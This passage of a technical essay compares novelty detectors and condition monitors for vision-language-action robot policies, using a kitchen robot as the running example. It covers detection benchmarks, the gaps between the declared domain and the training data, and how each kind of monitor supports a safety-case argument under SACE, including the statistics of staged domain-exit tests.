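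The bound on false alarms also no longer holds when conditions change. If the robot moves to another office, its new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones, and a detector calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate might raise an alarm on every run.

### Detectors for learned robot policies

Roboticists call a learned controller a *policy*. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Most detectors for such policies work on values that the policy computes from the image, rather than on the raw image. These values should retain more of what matters for the task.

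Lyu and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance between the internal state of π0, a model of this kind, and its states in demonstrations and successful runs. They read the state shortly before the model produces a movement, when that state combines the camera images, the instruction and the position of the arm. In a simulated benchmark, the robot handled groceries such as ketchup and milk 600 times and failed 259 times. The distance had an AUC of 0.92, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

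At the threshold Lyu and colleagues chose, the detector flagged 156 of the 259 failed runs (60%) and only 3 of the 341 successful ones. The flagged runs included all 65 cases in which the robot entered an unsafe state. However, they chose the threshold using labelled successes and failures, not conformal calibration. Their conformal guarantee covers a separate part of the system that ranks possible movements.

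They also tested the distance on a real UR5 arm with six tasks, such as placing a cube on a plate. Over 240 runs, half of them failures, the AUC was 0.91. They then put the object out of reach, so that the arm would stretch towards its limits. The arm's built-in protection had to stop it in all 20 trials without the detector, while the robot paused in time in 16 of 20 with it. This is a clear benefit, but the test covered only one kind of failure, which the researchers had set up themselves.

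*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect and compares nine novelty scores that need no examples of failure. The best one uses a network that turns observations from successful runs into ordinary random noise. The network turns an unfamiliar observation into numbers too large to be typical noise, and their size is the score. A conformal threshold that changes over time then limits false alarms. In one real-robot test, a policy trained to wipe up spills with white and grey towels received a green one. The green towel was unfamiliar, but the robot could still complete the task with it.

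In such a case, the alarm correctly signals novelty but is wrong as a prediction of failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to separate the two by adding a second signal. Their detector, FIPER, measures novelty with a fixed, random network and a second network trained to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network's error, which is larger on unfamiliar observations, is the novelty score. FIPER also samples a batch of possible movements from the policy and measures how scattered they are. Movements in tight groups, such as some to the left of an obstacle and some to the right, count as certain, while widely scattered movements count as uncertain.

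FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores have been high over a short period. Requiring both scores can never produce more alarms than using either one alone, so the conformal bound on false alarms still holds. But the rule can increase misses, because FIPER raises no alarm when the policy's movements in an unfamiliar scene are wrong but agree with each other.

Other detectors learn directly what failure looks like. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) learns from successful and failed runs to estimate the probability of failure from the internal features of a vision-language-action model. A high score means that the run resembles earlier failures, whether or not it is novel. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run "failure", even if the robot grasped the object perfectly and only dropped it at the end. Their detector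 learns from the same labels but looks for the moment when the failure score rises most sharply.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses labels for individual moments. Its monitor uses camera views of the robot to report the current phase of the task, whether the task has failed and whether it is complete. The monitor's average precision at detecting failures (a score that combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds) rose from 46% with 52 labelled runs to 72% with 100. This improvement shows how much the approach depends on labelled failures, which are expensive to collect on a real robot and dangerous to collect when people are involved.

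Novelty scores don't require examples of failures, but they detect failures only if those failures look unusual. Lyu and colleagues compared their distance with SAFE and FAIL-Detect on four groups of simulated tasks. On the grocery tasks, their distance, FAIL-Detect and one version of SAFE all scored above 0.9. On a group that tested spatial relations, all the methods scored between 0.51 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may miss failures that occur near familiar states. For example, a robot can put a cup in the wrong place while everything in the scene looks familiar.

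Detection can also come late. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, set the thresholds of several detectors so that 5% of successful runs caused an alarm. Two versions of SAFE had detected 72% and 77% of the failures by the end of a run, but 11% and 0% a quarter of the way through. Some of the runs that later failed had not yet gone wrong at that point, but if a robot relies on such an alarm to stop before contact, its designers need to know how early the alarm comes.

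Except for the unsafe states and the overstretched arm in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, the detectors had to detect failure at the task. A robot can fail at a task without hurting anyone, for example by leaving a cup on the table, and it can complete a task after hitting somebody's hand. None of the figures measures how often a detector misses a danger to people.

### Which data count as familiar?

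What counts as "the training data" is less obvious for a vision-language-action model than for the autoencoder and the digits. Its developers first train it on a vast collection of images, text and robot recordings, whose contents they often do not publish. Another team then trains it further on demonstrations of its own tasks. Lyu and colleagues used 100 demonstrations to adapt π0 to their UR5 arm. An input can be absent from those 100 demonstrations but common in the original collection, so whether it is novel depends on which set the detector uses as its reference.

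Suppose all the kitchen robot's demonstrations show white cups. A detector fitted to the demonstrations will flag a red cup, even though the original collection probably contains thousands of red cups and the robot may handle this one without difficulty. A detector fitted to the original collection would accept the red cup, but it might also accept a child, a dog and a lit stove, since pictures of those are common too. The team could rarely build this second detector, because doing so would require the original data.

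Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much the reference set affects failure detection. They used π0.5, a successor of π0, adapted to ten simulated tasks, and fitted detectors to examples from six of them. They then left three of the six out of the detectors' data and tested on those three, repeating this for all 20 possible choices. The policy stayed the same throughout and had been trained on the tasks left out of the detectors' data. The table gives the AUC for detecting failed runs.

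| Score | What it measures | All tasks in the detector's data | Tasks missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, on internal values | novelty | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FAIL-Detect, on image features | novelty | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FIPER, novelty score alone | novelty | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, movement score alone | uncertainty about movements | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| SAFE, simpler version | resemblance to past failures | 0.93 | 0.90 |
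| Progress probe | delay compared with successful runs | 0.91 | 0.90 |

All three novelty scores became much worse, even though the tasks were new only to the detector. The other scores fell only slightly or rose. The ranking was partly different on a real Franka arm, where FAIL-Detect on internal values reached 0.69 for missing tasks and the simpler version of SAFE reached only 0.60. That test is weak evidence for preferring either one, because it had 120 runs and scored individual moments rather than whole runs.

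Park and colleagues found a similar fall with another policy, OpenVLA. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone. For the Mahalanobis distance, it fell from 67% on tasks in the reference data to 51% on other tasks, where guessing gives 50%. Lyu and colleagues found almost no fall on their grocery tasks, where the AUC went from 0.98 to 0.97. The two groups' different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Lyu and colleagues compared failed and successful runs within each task, so a new task that raises every score by the same amount does not change the AUC. Park and colleagues compared the scores with a threshold that varies during the run but is calibrated in advance on successful runs. If a new task lifts every score above that threshold, every run causes an alarm. A robot at work also needs a threshold set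 in advance, so Park and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to what its users would experience.

The reference data also need not come from training. Römer and colleagues fit and calibrate FIPER using only a small set of the policy's own successful runs. "Novel" then means "unlike the situations in which this robot has succeeded", which is closer to what a team wants to know before relying on the robot. These runs also contain the policy's small wobbles and detours, which a human demonstrator would not produce.

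Whoever selects these runs has to decide what counts as success. If the kitchen robot clears a table while its arm passes close to somebody's face, a label based only on the dishes will put that run in the reference set, and the detector will treat similar runs as normal. The team also has to decide whether the reference data should include runs that caused false alarms. Adding them changes the score of every other input, so the old threshold loses its guarantee and the team needs fresh calibration runs to set a new one.

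## Are "outside the declared domain" and "unlike the training data" the same thing?

The two differ because people choose the declared domain, whereas the training distribution depends on what somebody recorded. Careful developers write the declaration first, then collect data to match it, but they may record too little of a condition they allow, or keep useful recordings of a condition they later forbid. The controller can also make an error on an input that satisfies the declaration and resembles the training data.

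### Three sets of inputs

Dario and colleagues compare the declared domain, the training distribution and the model scope as sets of camera images. The domain contains every image the camera could take while all the declared conditions hold. The training distribution contains the images that could have come from the same source as the training data. The model scope contains the images on which the network is right, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f is the network and Ω(x) is the correct answer for image x. If the kitchen robot's developers retrain its network on the same recordings with different settings, the scope changes but the other two sets do not. Nobody can determine the scope's boundary, because that would require the correct answer for every possible image.

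Dario and colleagues derive three threats from these sets and match a type of monitor to each:

- A *domain violation* is an input from outside the declared conditions. A condition monitor, usually a set of rules that reads other sensors as well as the camera, should reject it before it reaches the network.
- An *out-of-distribution threat* is an input that the domain allows but the training data do not cover. A novelty detector should reject it by examining the input alone.
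- An *in-distribution error* is a wrong answer on a familiar input. Only a monitor that examines the network's internal values or its outputs has a chance of catching it.

Under this scheme, many of the detectors that roboticists use for novelty belong to the last type. Lyu and colleagues, for example, measured the Mahalanobis distance on the internal state of π0. A large distance may mean that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Dario and colleagues would therefore judge these detectors by how many of the network's errors they catch.

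In their diagram, the training distribution lies entirely inside the domain. They chose this because safety authorities recommend specifying the domain first and then collecting data to represent it. They write that, in theory, neither set has to contain the other. They also draw the model scope inside the domain, on the grounds that the network should never receive an input from outside it. Both choices make the diagram easier to use but leave no place for inputs outside the domain that resemble the training data.

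Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide the terms differently. They treat leaving the domain as one kind of OOD and rely on OOD detection to notice it. Their example is a car built to read traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain but poorly covered by the data. The network may also fail to learn a third sign because of how its developers trained it.

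The disagreement is partly about words, since Hodge and colleagues use "OOD detection" for a wide family of techniques. But a team that reads "OOD detection covers domain exits" and installs only a novelty score will have a gap in its monitoring. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates two requirements. The system should ensure that a learned component receives only inputs that lie within its defined input space, and that those inputs match the distribution its developers considered.

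### Four cases in the kitchen

The table applies the three sets to the kitchen robot. The last column shows which monitor should react if both work perfectly. Real monitors may react differently.

| Event | Inside the declared domain? | Like the training data? | Does the controller cope? | Monitor with cause to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child, often seen in the training videos, comes within reach of the arm | No | Yes | Usually | Condition monitor |
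| The robot reaches hard, dry tiles with a pattern like a rug | Yes | No | Unknown | Novelty detector |
| A power cut darkens the room | No | No | Probably not | Both |
| The robot drops a transparent glass from a table it clears every day | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |

The two monitors can look interchangeable because they respond alike to events such as the power cut. They should respond differently to the tiles, because the declaration allows any hard, dry floor and so the condition monitor should not raise an alarm. If it identifies floors with a camera, though, it might misclassify the pattern as a rug and falsely report a domain exit.

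The dropped glass satisfies every declared condition, and glasses like it appear in the demonstrations. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain such errors in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*: a model may predict badly on inputs that were rare in its finite training set, even when the robot's surroundings follow exactly the same distribution as the training data. If only two of 100 demonstrations include a glass, the network has few examples from which to learn where a transparent edge lies.

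### Limits that exist because the harm would be worse

Children can be outside the declared domain even if the robot has often seen them in training. Suppose the team recorded many of its demonstrations in a family home, where children stood at the table while a person steered the arm. The network learned to clear the table around them, and it now brushes against somebody once in 10,000 movements, whether that person is an adult or a child. The gripper would touch an adult on the forearm, but a small child's face is at that height. The developers forbid children within reach because the same error would do them more harm.

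A novelty score cannot replace this limit, because it depends on the input and the reference data, neither of which includes how badly a collision would injure someone. A cup of boiling water can look exactly like a cup of cold water to the camera, so the two images get the same score, although only the boiling water would scald someone if it spilled. Collecting more data makes the mismatch worse, because each new recording of a child lowers the score for children while the danger to a child's face stays the same.

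Dario and colleagues give a fall in performance as the reason for declared limits, which fits the 150-lux limit but not the limit on children. An example from Sinha and colleagues comes closer to explaining the limit on children. For a delivery drone, failing to detect a distant bird matters less than failing to detect a nearby tree. The model makes the same kind of error in both cases, but the consequences depend on the rest of the situation.

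Writing down the reason for each limit is therefore useful. If the developers train the network on dim images and it then passes new tests at 100 lux, they have grounds for lowering the light limit. Better performance around children would reduce the number of collisions, but the developers would still have to show that the remaining collisions were rare enough, given the injuries they could cause.

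### When the training data include forbidden conditions

Familiar but forbidden inputs also occur in real data. Dario and colleagues trained a network to find runways using LARD, a public data set whose training set has 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. They compared the aircraft's position and attitude for each image with their declared landing approach, which required, for example, that the aircraft be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most four degrees to either side. Only 7,868 images (64%) met these limits. The declaration also required clear weather and a fully visible runway, but they checked only the geometry, so the share that met every condition could be even lower.

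The researchers removed the other 4,344 images before training. Suppose they had instead fitted a novelty detector to all 12,212 images and set its threshold to flag 1% of them, or about 122. Even if all of these came from outside the declared approach, the detector would have accepted the remaining 4,222 of the 4,344 images outside it, or 97%. A threshold low enough to reject all 4,344 would reject at least 36% of the data.

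Removing the forbidden images helps, but the two boundaries still don't match. The novelty detector that Dario and colleagues used measures the same image properties as the one on the drone, such as brightness, and a view from five degrees to the side of the runway can have the same values as a view from three degrees. The 64% comes from one collection of aircraft images, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the mismatch on a ground robot. A robot team that reuses public recordings still has the same reason to check them against its own declaration.

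*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements for the detector. Every input it accepts as familiar should lie inside the declared domain and inside the region where the network is certain of its answer. Developers can check these requirements separately. For the first, they look for recordings from outside the domain that the detector accepts. For the second, they run the network on many slightly altered copies of an image, because the network's own confidence may be too high.

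The first test needs recordings of forbidden conditions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that car makers collect them while the sensors are used only for driver assistance, which people use in all reasonable situations. The makers would then restrict the domain when they upgrade to automated driving. Similarly, the kitchen robot's team could record children and carpets while a person steers the robot, as long as it uses these recordings to test the detector and keeps them out of the reference data.

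If a detector met the first requirement perfectly, it would catch every domain exit and the team would not need a condition monitor. This is often impossible, as an example from the same paper shows. If the domain is the city of Munich, a standard detector is unlikely to tell whether an image comes from Munich or from another German city. Cheng and colleagues advise developers to declare attributes that an image can show, such as the weather or the features of pedestrians. Following this advice makes the detector easier to analyse, but a team cannot always do so. The kitchen robot might be allowed to work in only one of two identical kitchens, and it would need its map to know which one it was in.

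A detector can also miss visible attributes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance on its internal values could pick out images of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them. A robot controller trained only around adults may likewise represent a child as just another person. If so, deleting every recording of a child from the training data would not make the detector flag children as unfamiliar.

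Li and colleagues conclude that such a score measures whether the network's internal values are unusual, while people want to know whether the image comes from a different distribution. They found that using only the most informative internal features raised the AUC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the best features for finding one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding others, so developers would have to know in advance which kind they were looking for.

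### Deriving the domain from the data

Another way to bring the domain and the data together is to start from the data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this because experts often cannot specify in advance how conditions depend on one another. They describe each recorded situation by measurable parameters, such as speed or altitude, and place a bell-shaped function around it. The functions combine into a score between 0 and 1:

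α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − αₙ(x))

Here αᵢ(x) is the value at x of the function around the i-th recording. A situation belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold.

Suppose the kitchen robot has two recordings, at 300 and 400 lux, and each function has a width of 50 lux. At 350 lux, each function has a height of 0.61, and the combined score is 1 − 0.39², or 0.85. At 500 lux, the score is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes 350 lux but not 500, until somebody records the robot working in brighter light. Developers can also supply situations they know are outside the domain, and the method narrows the nearby functions until those situations score low enough.

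In this approach, the domain and the region covered by data largely coincide by construction. Christensen and colleagues tested it on synthetic examples and an aviation case. It could help a robotics team find combinations of conditions that the team has never recorded, but it does not solve the problem of the child. If the team treats its recordings from the family home as normal, the method will put children inside the domain. The team can mark those recordings as forbidden, but then the boundary again comes from somebody's judgement about harm.

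### Good novelty detection and missed errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of model scope in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They asked how many of a network's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. Their labelled images came from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small pictures of objects and animals, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each of these three collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, small changes designed to make a network fail. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 tests.

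The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that never made a mistake about novelty. Its median recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected, was below 0.93 in the 18 tests with new kinds of object. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. Recall was even lower in the tests with altered images and attacks, where the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

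Their brightness example shows how both problems arise. One network classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR10 test images correctly and 80.4% of the same images after moderate brightening. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 of each and rejects only the brightened images. It stops 196 errors but misses the 63 errors on the original images, so its recall is 76%. It also rejects 804 correct answers. Accuracy falls gradually as brightness increases further, to 55.2% and then 37.9%, so whether to count moderately brightened images as unfamiliar is a matter of choice.

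The recall also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If half of the images are new, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If only one image in 100 is new, the detector catches 14%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images. A robot that works in the same kitchen every day is closer to the second situation, although its error rates could be very different from those of an image classifier.

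Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that those best at detecting novelty were not always best at detecting errors. A monitor that records the ranges of the network's internal values caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor by novelty scores could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

Evidence from robots is clearer for harmless novelty, such as the green towel in the wiping test, than for errors on familiar inputs. Römer and colleagues made five tasks unfamiliar, for example by changing the size of blocks or the starting position of a chair that a mobile robot had to push. They tested an existing novelty score, which measures the distance to the nearest cluster of internal values from successful runs. On average, it raised an alarm in 76% of the runs that succeeded, so a robot that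 stopped at every alarm would be of little use. Some of those runs took place under familiar conditions, so harmless novelty does not account for all the false alarms.

### Rejecting the unfamiliar as a precaution

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that an alarm can be justified even if it doesn't predict an error. The developers have never tested the robot on patterned tiles, so they have no evidence that it is safe there, and stopping is the cautious choice. Dario and colleagues call this a precautionary principle. Their experiments on runway images show that following this principle can cause a monitor to reject many images the network would have handled, but they accept these rejections when abnormal images are rare.

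The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Nobody can compute the model scope while the robot is working, and a test set cannot provide an error rate for something it doesn't contain. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that a household robot could decline to handle an unfamiliar object that it might drop and damage.

How much caution is reasonable depends on how much time an unnecessary stop wastes and how much harm a stop could prevent. Suppose an unnecessary stop wastes one minute of somebody's time and a broken plate wastes 30. Stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakage is greater than one in 30. The developers don't know that chance on the patterned tiles, but if the robot completes 89 independent trial runs there without breaking anything, they can be 95% confident that the chance is below one in 30. They can then add the tiles to the reference data, since a lack of evidence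 no longer justifies the alarm. For an injury, the acceptable chance would be far smaller and showing that the robot meets it would take far more trials, so stopping would remain justified for much longer.

Familiar inputs are not necessarily safe. The demonstrations with glasses show that a person steering the arm could pick up a glass, but the network may still fail to. Guérin and colleagues propose fitting monitors only to training inputs that the network handles correctly. When they did this with a simple monitor, its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision (the share of rejected images that really were errors) stayed at 0.68. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no extra work when the developers already know which training answers were wrong. For a robot, they would first have to run the controller and record where it failed.

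## Which kind of monitor supports a safety-case argument?

Somebody other than the developers, such as the office's safety officer, has to accept the kitchen robot's safety case before the robot starts work. The officer will ask whether the robot is safe on an ordinary afternoon, and also what happens when the lights fail or a child walks in. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, offer a pattern of argument that covers both questions. For the kitchen robot, its main claims would be:

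1. The robot is safe enough while all six declared conditions hold.
2. The robot recognises when it is leaving its declared domain.
3. The robot remains safe enough after leaving.

A condition monitor best supports the second claim, because that claim is about declared conditions and the monitor checks each of them. A novelty detector provides weak evidence for that claim and is more useful for testing an assumption behind the first claim, that the training data cover the domain.

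SACE is guidance from the University of York, not a law or a certification standard. Version 1.1, published in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage, so the stage on leaving the operating domain is largely unchanged from the first issue in 2022.

### The argument about leaving the domain

Hawkins and colleagues warn that a robot may keep working autonomously after leaving its operating domain. The surroundings may change without warning, the robot may recognise the boundary too late, or there may be nobody to take over. Sometimes the boundary is unclear. In one of their examples, a farm robot is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and the rain turns to sleet. A freshly mopped kitchen floor raises the same difficulty as it dries. The developers must decide how wet is too wet before they can test any monitor against that condition.

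Stage 7 of SACE divides the argument about leaving the domain into three claims and lists the documents that developers need for each.

| Claim | Documents that support it | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recognises the boundary | How the robot interprets the boundary; how recognition could fail, and what prevents harm when it does | An alarm level of 175 lux for a declared minimum of 150; tests for late and missing alarms |
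| The robot stays safe outside | The main features of the surroundings outside; the hazards there; the risks each stakeholder accepts; a minimum-risk strategy, its justification and its test results | A dark kitchen with people in it; a rule to stop and keep the cup level; trials of that rule |
| The robot stays safe while crossing | A model of the possible transitions; an assessment of the unsafe ones | A block on starting the robot in the dark |

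A robot cannot recognize the boundary perfectly, so it has to use an approximation, which the developers must write down and justify. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose declared domain includes a maximum rainfall. The car treats that limit as reached when its automatic wipers switch to rapid. This is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the declared maximum. The kitchen robot's developers can justify their alarm level of 175 lux in the same way.

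The developers then have to work out how recognition could fail. For each condition, Hawkins and colleagues distinguish four situations: the robot approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, or re-enters. In each one, the robot may recognize the situation at the wrong time, identify it incorrectly, or keep its last result for too short or too long. That makes 12 questions for each condition and 72 for the robot's six conditions. Suppose the robot has stopped in a dark kitchen and somebody opens the door to a bright corridor. If the robot treats one second of bright light as a return to its domain, it will start moving just as the door closes. The developers can prevent this by requiring 30 seconds of sufficient light before the robot resumes.

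The transition model has four states, depending on whether the robot is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. Suppose a cleaner presses the start button before anyone has turned on the lights. The robot would go from idle to autonomous operation while outside its domain, a transition that, according to Hawkins and colleagues, should never happen. A monitor that starts with the controller is too late to prevent this, so every condition check has to pass before the controller starts.

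With either monitor, the developers must still show that the robot stays safe after an alarm, but the choice of monitor affects how hard this is. A condition monitor's alarm identifies the failed condition, so the developers can write a separate response for each one. The robot might stop where it is in the dark but back away from a puddle. A novelty alarm usually doesn't identify the cause, so the robot needs one response that is acceptable whatever the cause. The developers then have to justify that response without a list of causes, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that people can analyse only the features of the outside surroundings that they can imagine. Asking a person to take over is not a simple solution, because the person needs time to understand the situation. Hawkins and colleagues give a figure of around 35 seconds for a driver to regain stable steering after taking over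 from an automated car.

### Counting staged exits

The developers can test the light check by causing domain exits on purpose. They start the robot in a bright room, dim the lamps to below 150 lux and record whether the alarm goes off within the permitted time. An exit without an alarm counts as a miss. A calibrated light meter beside the robot shows whether and when the light fell below the limit.

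Suppose the developers stage 299 exits from the operating domain and the monitor detects all of them. If its true miss rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, and a higher miss rate would make it smaller. The developers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. With one miss, they would need 473 trials to make the same statement. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need 2,995 trials without a miss.

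The result applies only to exits like the ones the developers staged. If every test darkens the whole room, for example, the result does not apply to a gripper that reaches into shadow while the robot's head stays in the light. If the developers dim the same lamp 299 times in front of the same sensor, they learn little more than from a few trials, because any fault in that sensor affects every trial alike. They should vary the lamps, the dimming speed, the robot's position and the individual robot, preferably in the proportions they expect in real kitchens.

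A good result for light also does not apply to wet floors. Testing all six conditions to the same standard takes 1,794 exits. If the developers divide 300 trials equally among the conditions and see no misses, each condition has only 50 trials, and they can claim only that the miss rate for any one condition is below 5.8%.

Staging is harder when the condition is about children, because it would be unsafe to send 299 children towards a moving arm. The developers can instead switch off the arm's motors and record whether the monitor reacts, or use child-sized dummies. If they use dummies, they have to show that the person detector responds to a dummy as it does to a child. Hawkins and colleagues require a similar justification for any test environment. They also caution that testing alone may not be enough for a complex boundary, since tests can only sample it, and they suggest adding simulation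 and analysis. A few hundred trials can cover the light limit well because it is a single number, but a rule that combines light, distance and the number of people has many more places where recognition could fail.

The safety officer cares about injuries rather than missed alarms. Suppose a child comes within reach 100 times a year and the monitor misses 1% of these cases, or one a year. If the robot makes 20 movements before the child leaves and touches somebody once in 10,000 movements, it will touch a child about once in 500 years. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would touch a child about twice a year. This estimate is too low if the monitor and the controller tend to miss the same children. A cabinet that hides a child from the monitor's camera may also hide the child from the controller, and the arm is then much more likely than usual to hit the child.

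### What a novelty detector's results can support

The developers could put a novelty detector through the same 299 exits. It might detect all of them if the reference data contain few dark images. The developers would then have a measured miss rate, but no part of the detector would correspond to the 150-lux limit, so the safety officer could not trace the declared condition to the check that enforces it. The developers would also have to repeat the trials whenever they refitted the detector to new recordings. A condition monitor that uses a trained person detector also needs repeat trials when that detector is retrained, but its simple checks, such as the one for light, do not.

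A claim about the false-alarm rate is easier to support, because conformal calibration limits that rate as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs. This limit helps developers show that the robot will be useful, since people soon switch off a robot that keeps stopping for no reason. But the limit is not evidence that the detector will react when it should.

For that, the developers need a detection rate. Suppose they test the detector with 299 unfamiliar objects and scenes, including balloons, mirrors and a dog, and it reacts to every one. By the same arithmetic as before, the miss rate is below 1% for things drawn from the same collection. But the collection includes only circumstances the developers thought of, and the safety officer wants to know about the others. For the light check, the developers could describe the full range of events they were sampling, which was all the ways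 the light can fall below 150 lux. They can't draw a fair sample of unforeseen conditions, because nobody can describe the full range of those.

The developers could ask another team to choose the test objects and keep them secret, so that the developers couldn't tune the detector to the test. The resulting detection rate would be better evidence than one measured on the developers' own collection, but it would only cover surprises that the other team can imagine. The rate for real surprises in an office kitchen could still be very different.

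A novelty detector can better support the claim that the training data cover the domain. SACE leaves learned components to companion guidance called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), so the claim about data would belong in that part of the safety case. Suppose the robot makes 100 independent runs in a new office while all six declared conditions hold. With a threshold calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, the developers expect about five alarms, but they get 15. The true rate for a particular threshold might be as high as 8%, but even then 15 or more alarms would occur by chance in only about one in 75 such sets of 100 runs. The new office therefore probably differs from the reference data in a way that the declaration allows, and the developers need to find out whether the difference matters to the robot. They would have learned much less from five alarms,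 because the detector might not respond to the differences that matter.

The detector can also supply evidence after deployment, from unfamiliar inputs that arise in real use. Suppose the robots work for 1,000 hours and the developers review the video of every alarm. Some alarms may reveal a condition that nobody declared, such as a dog that visits on Fridays. To learn what the detector missed, the developers also have to review some of the video without alarms. If they pick 100 one-minute clips of it at random and find nothing new, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the minutes without alarms contain an overlooked condition. But 1,000 hours is 60,000 minutes, so nearly 1,800 minutes could still contain one.

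### Unexpected events in the design argument

Hawkins and colleagues deal with unexpected events mainly in an earlier part of the safety case, on the robot's design. In that part, developers argue separately for the measures that make the robot robust, those that let it tolerate its own faults, and any runtime monitoring.

Robustness here means that the robot keeps working correctly in adverse situations that nobody explicitly defined. For example, the sensors might miss an object that the declared domain omits, or odd lighting might make the robot detect objects that are not there. The developers cannot list every such event, but they can foresee the type of failure and design for it. Hawkins and colleagues recommend redundancy, provided that the duplicate parts differ enough not to fail together. The kitchen robot could have a pressure-sensitive skin that stops the arm on contact with a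 child, a dog or anything else solid, without having to classify what it touched. The skin would limit the harm from a collision but wouldn't prevent the first contact.

Hawkins and colleagues use "runtime monitoring" to mean checking the robot's behaviour against defined limits or predictions. They consider setting those limits correctly one of the biggest challenges. A monitor can also follow trends, such as a slow decline in performance that might precede an unsafe event. It should be independent of the components it monitors, although it may use the same inputs.

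A team could present a novelty detector in this part of the safety case as either a robustness measure or a runtime monitor. The independence requirement favours detectors that work on the raw camera image. A detector that reads the policy's internal state, such as the one Lyu and colleagues built for π0, cannot count as a separate safeguard against the policy's errors in interpreting an image.

### Is the list of conditions complete?

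A condition monitor can detect every exit staged in a test and still let the robot work next to a dog if the declared conditions don't mention dogs. A critic can therefore object that the monitor only shifts the burden of proof to the claim that the list of conditions is complete. SACE requires developers to support this claim by showing that the domain covers every element of the surroundings that may affect the robot's safe operation.

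Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, accept that a complete definition may be impossible for a robot in an open environment, but argue that developers need to describe only what affects safety. Developers can identify this by alternating between design and safety analysis. The first description is deliberately rough. For an office robot, it might include only moving objects, living or mechanical, and fixed ones, such as furniture and walls. The developers then add what the robot can do by itself and the scenarios it will meet, analyse what could go wrong, and refine the description where needed. They repeat this process after each new design decision, such as the choice of a sensor.

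One of their examples is moisture. Water may affect the robot by lying where it drives or by obscuring a camera lens, and the developers cannot tell how much either matters until they know the robot's tasks, tyres and camera. The kitchen robot's declaration lists a dry floor as a condition but has no condition for the lens. This kind of analysis could lead its developers to ask what happens when somebody opens a hot dishwasher and steam covers the camera. They would then add a seventh condition or change the design.

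Starting with rough categories also helps with the dog, because "living things that move" includes dogs, unlike "adults and children". But broad conditions are harder to check. If the developers forbid every living thing within reach except two adults, they need a sensor that can detect dogs, cats and parrots. Rough categories can also hide differences that matter. Hawkins and colleagues warn that describing doors without their material may overlook translucent ones, which a laser scanner may not detect. They also recommend listing children separately from adults where the difference affects safety.

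The analysis may show that the robot can handle some combinations of conditions only with restrictions. For these, Osborne and Hawkins propose a reduced domain, in which the robot keeps working under tighter limits. The kitchen robot might move at half speed whenever the light is between 150 and 250 lux and somebody is nearby. Researchers in automated driving first applied the idea to faults in the vehicle, and Osborne and Hawkins extend it to changes in the surroundings. They offer the whole method for review and illustrate it with a robot they are developing, so it is a reasoned but untested proposal.

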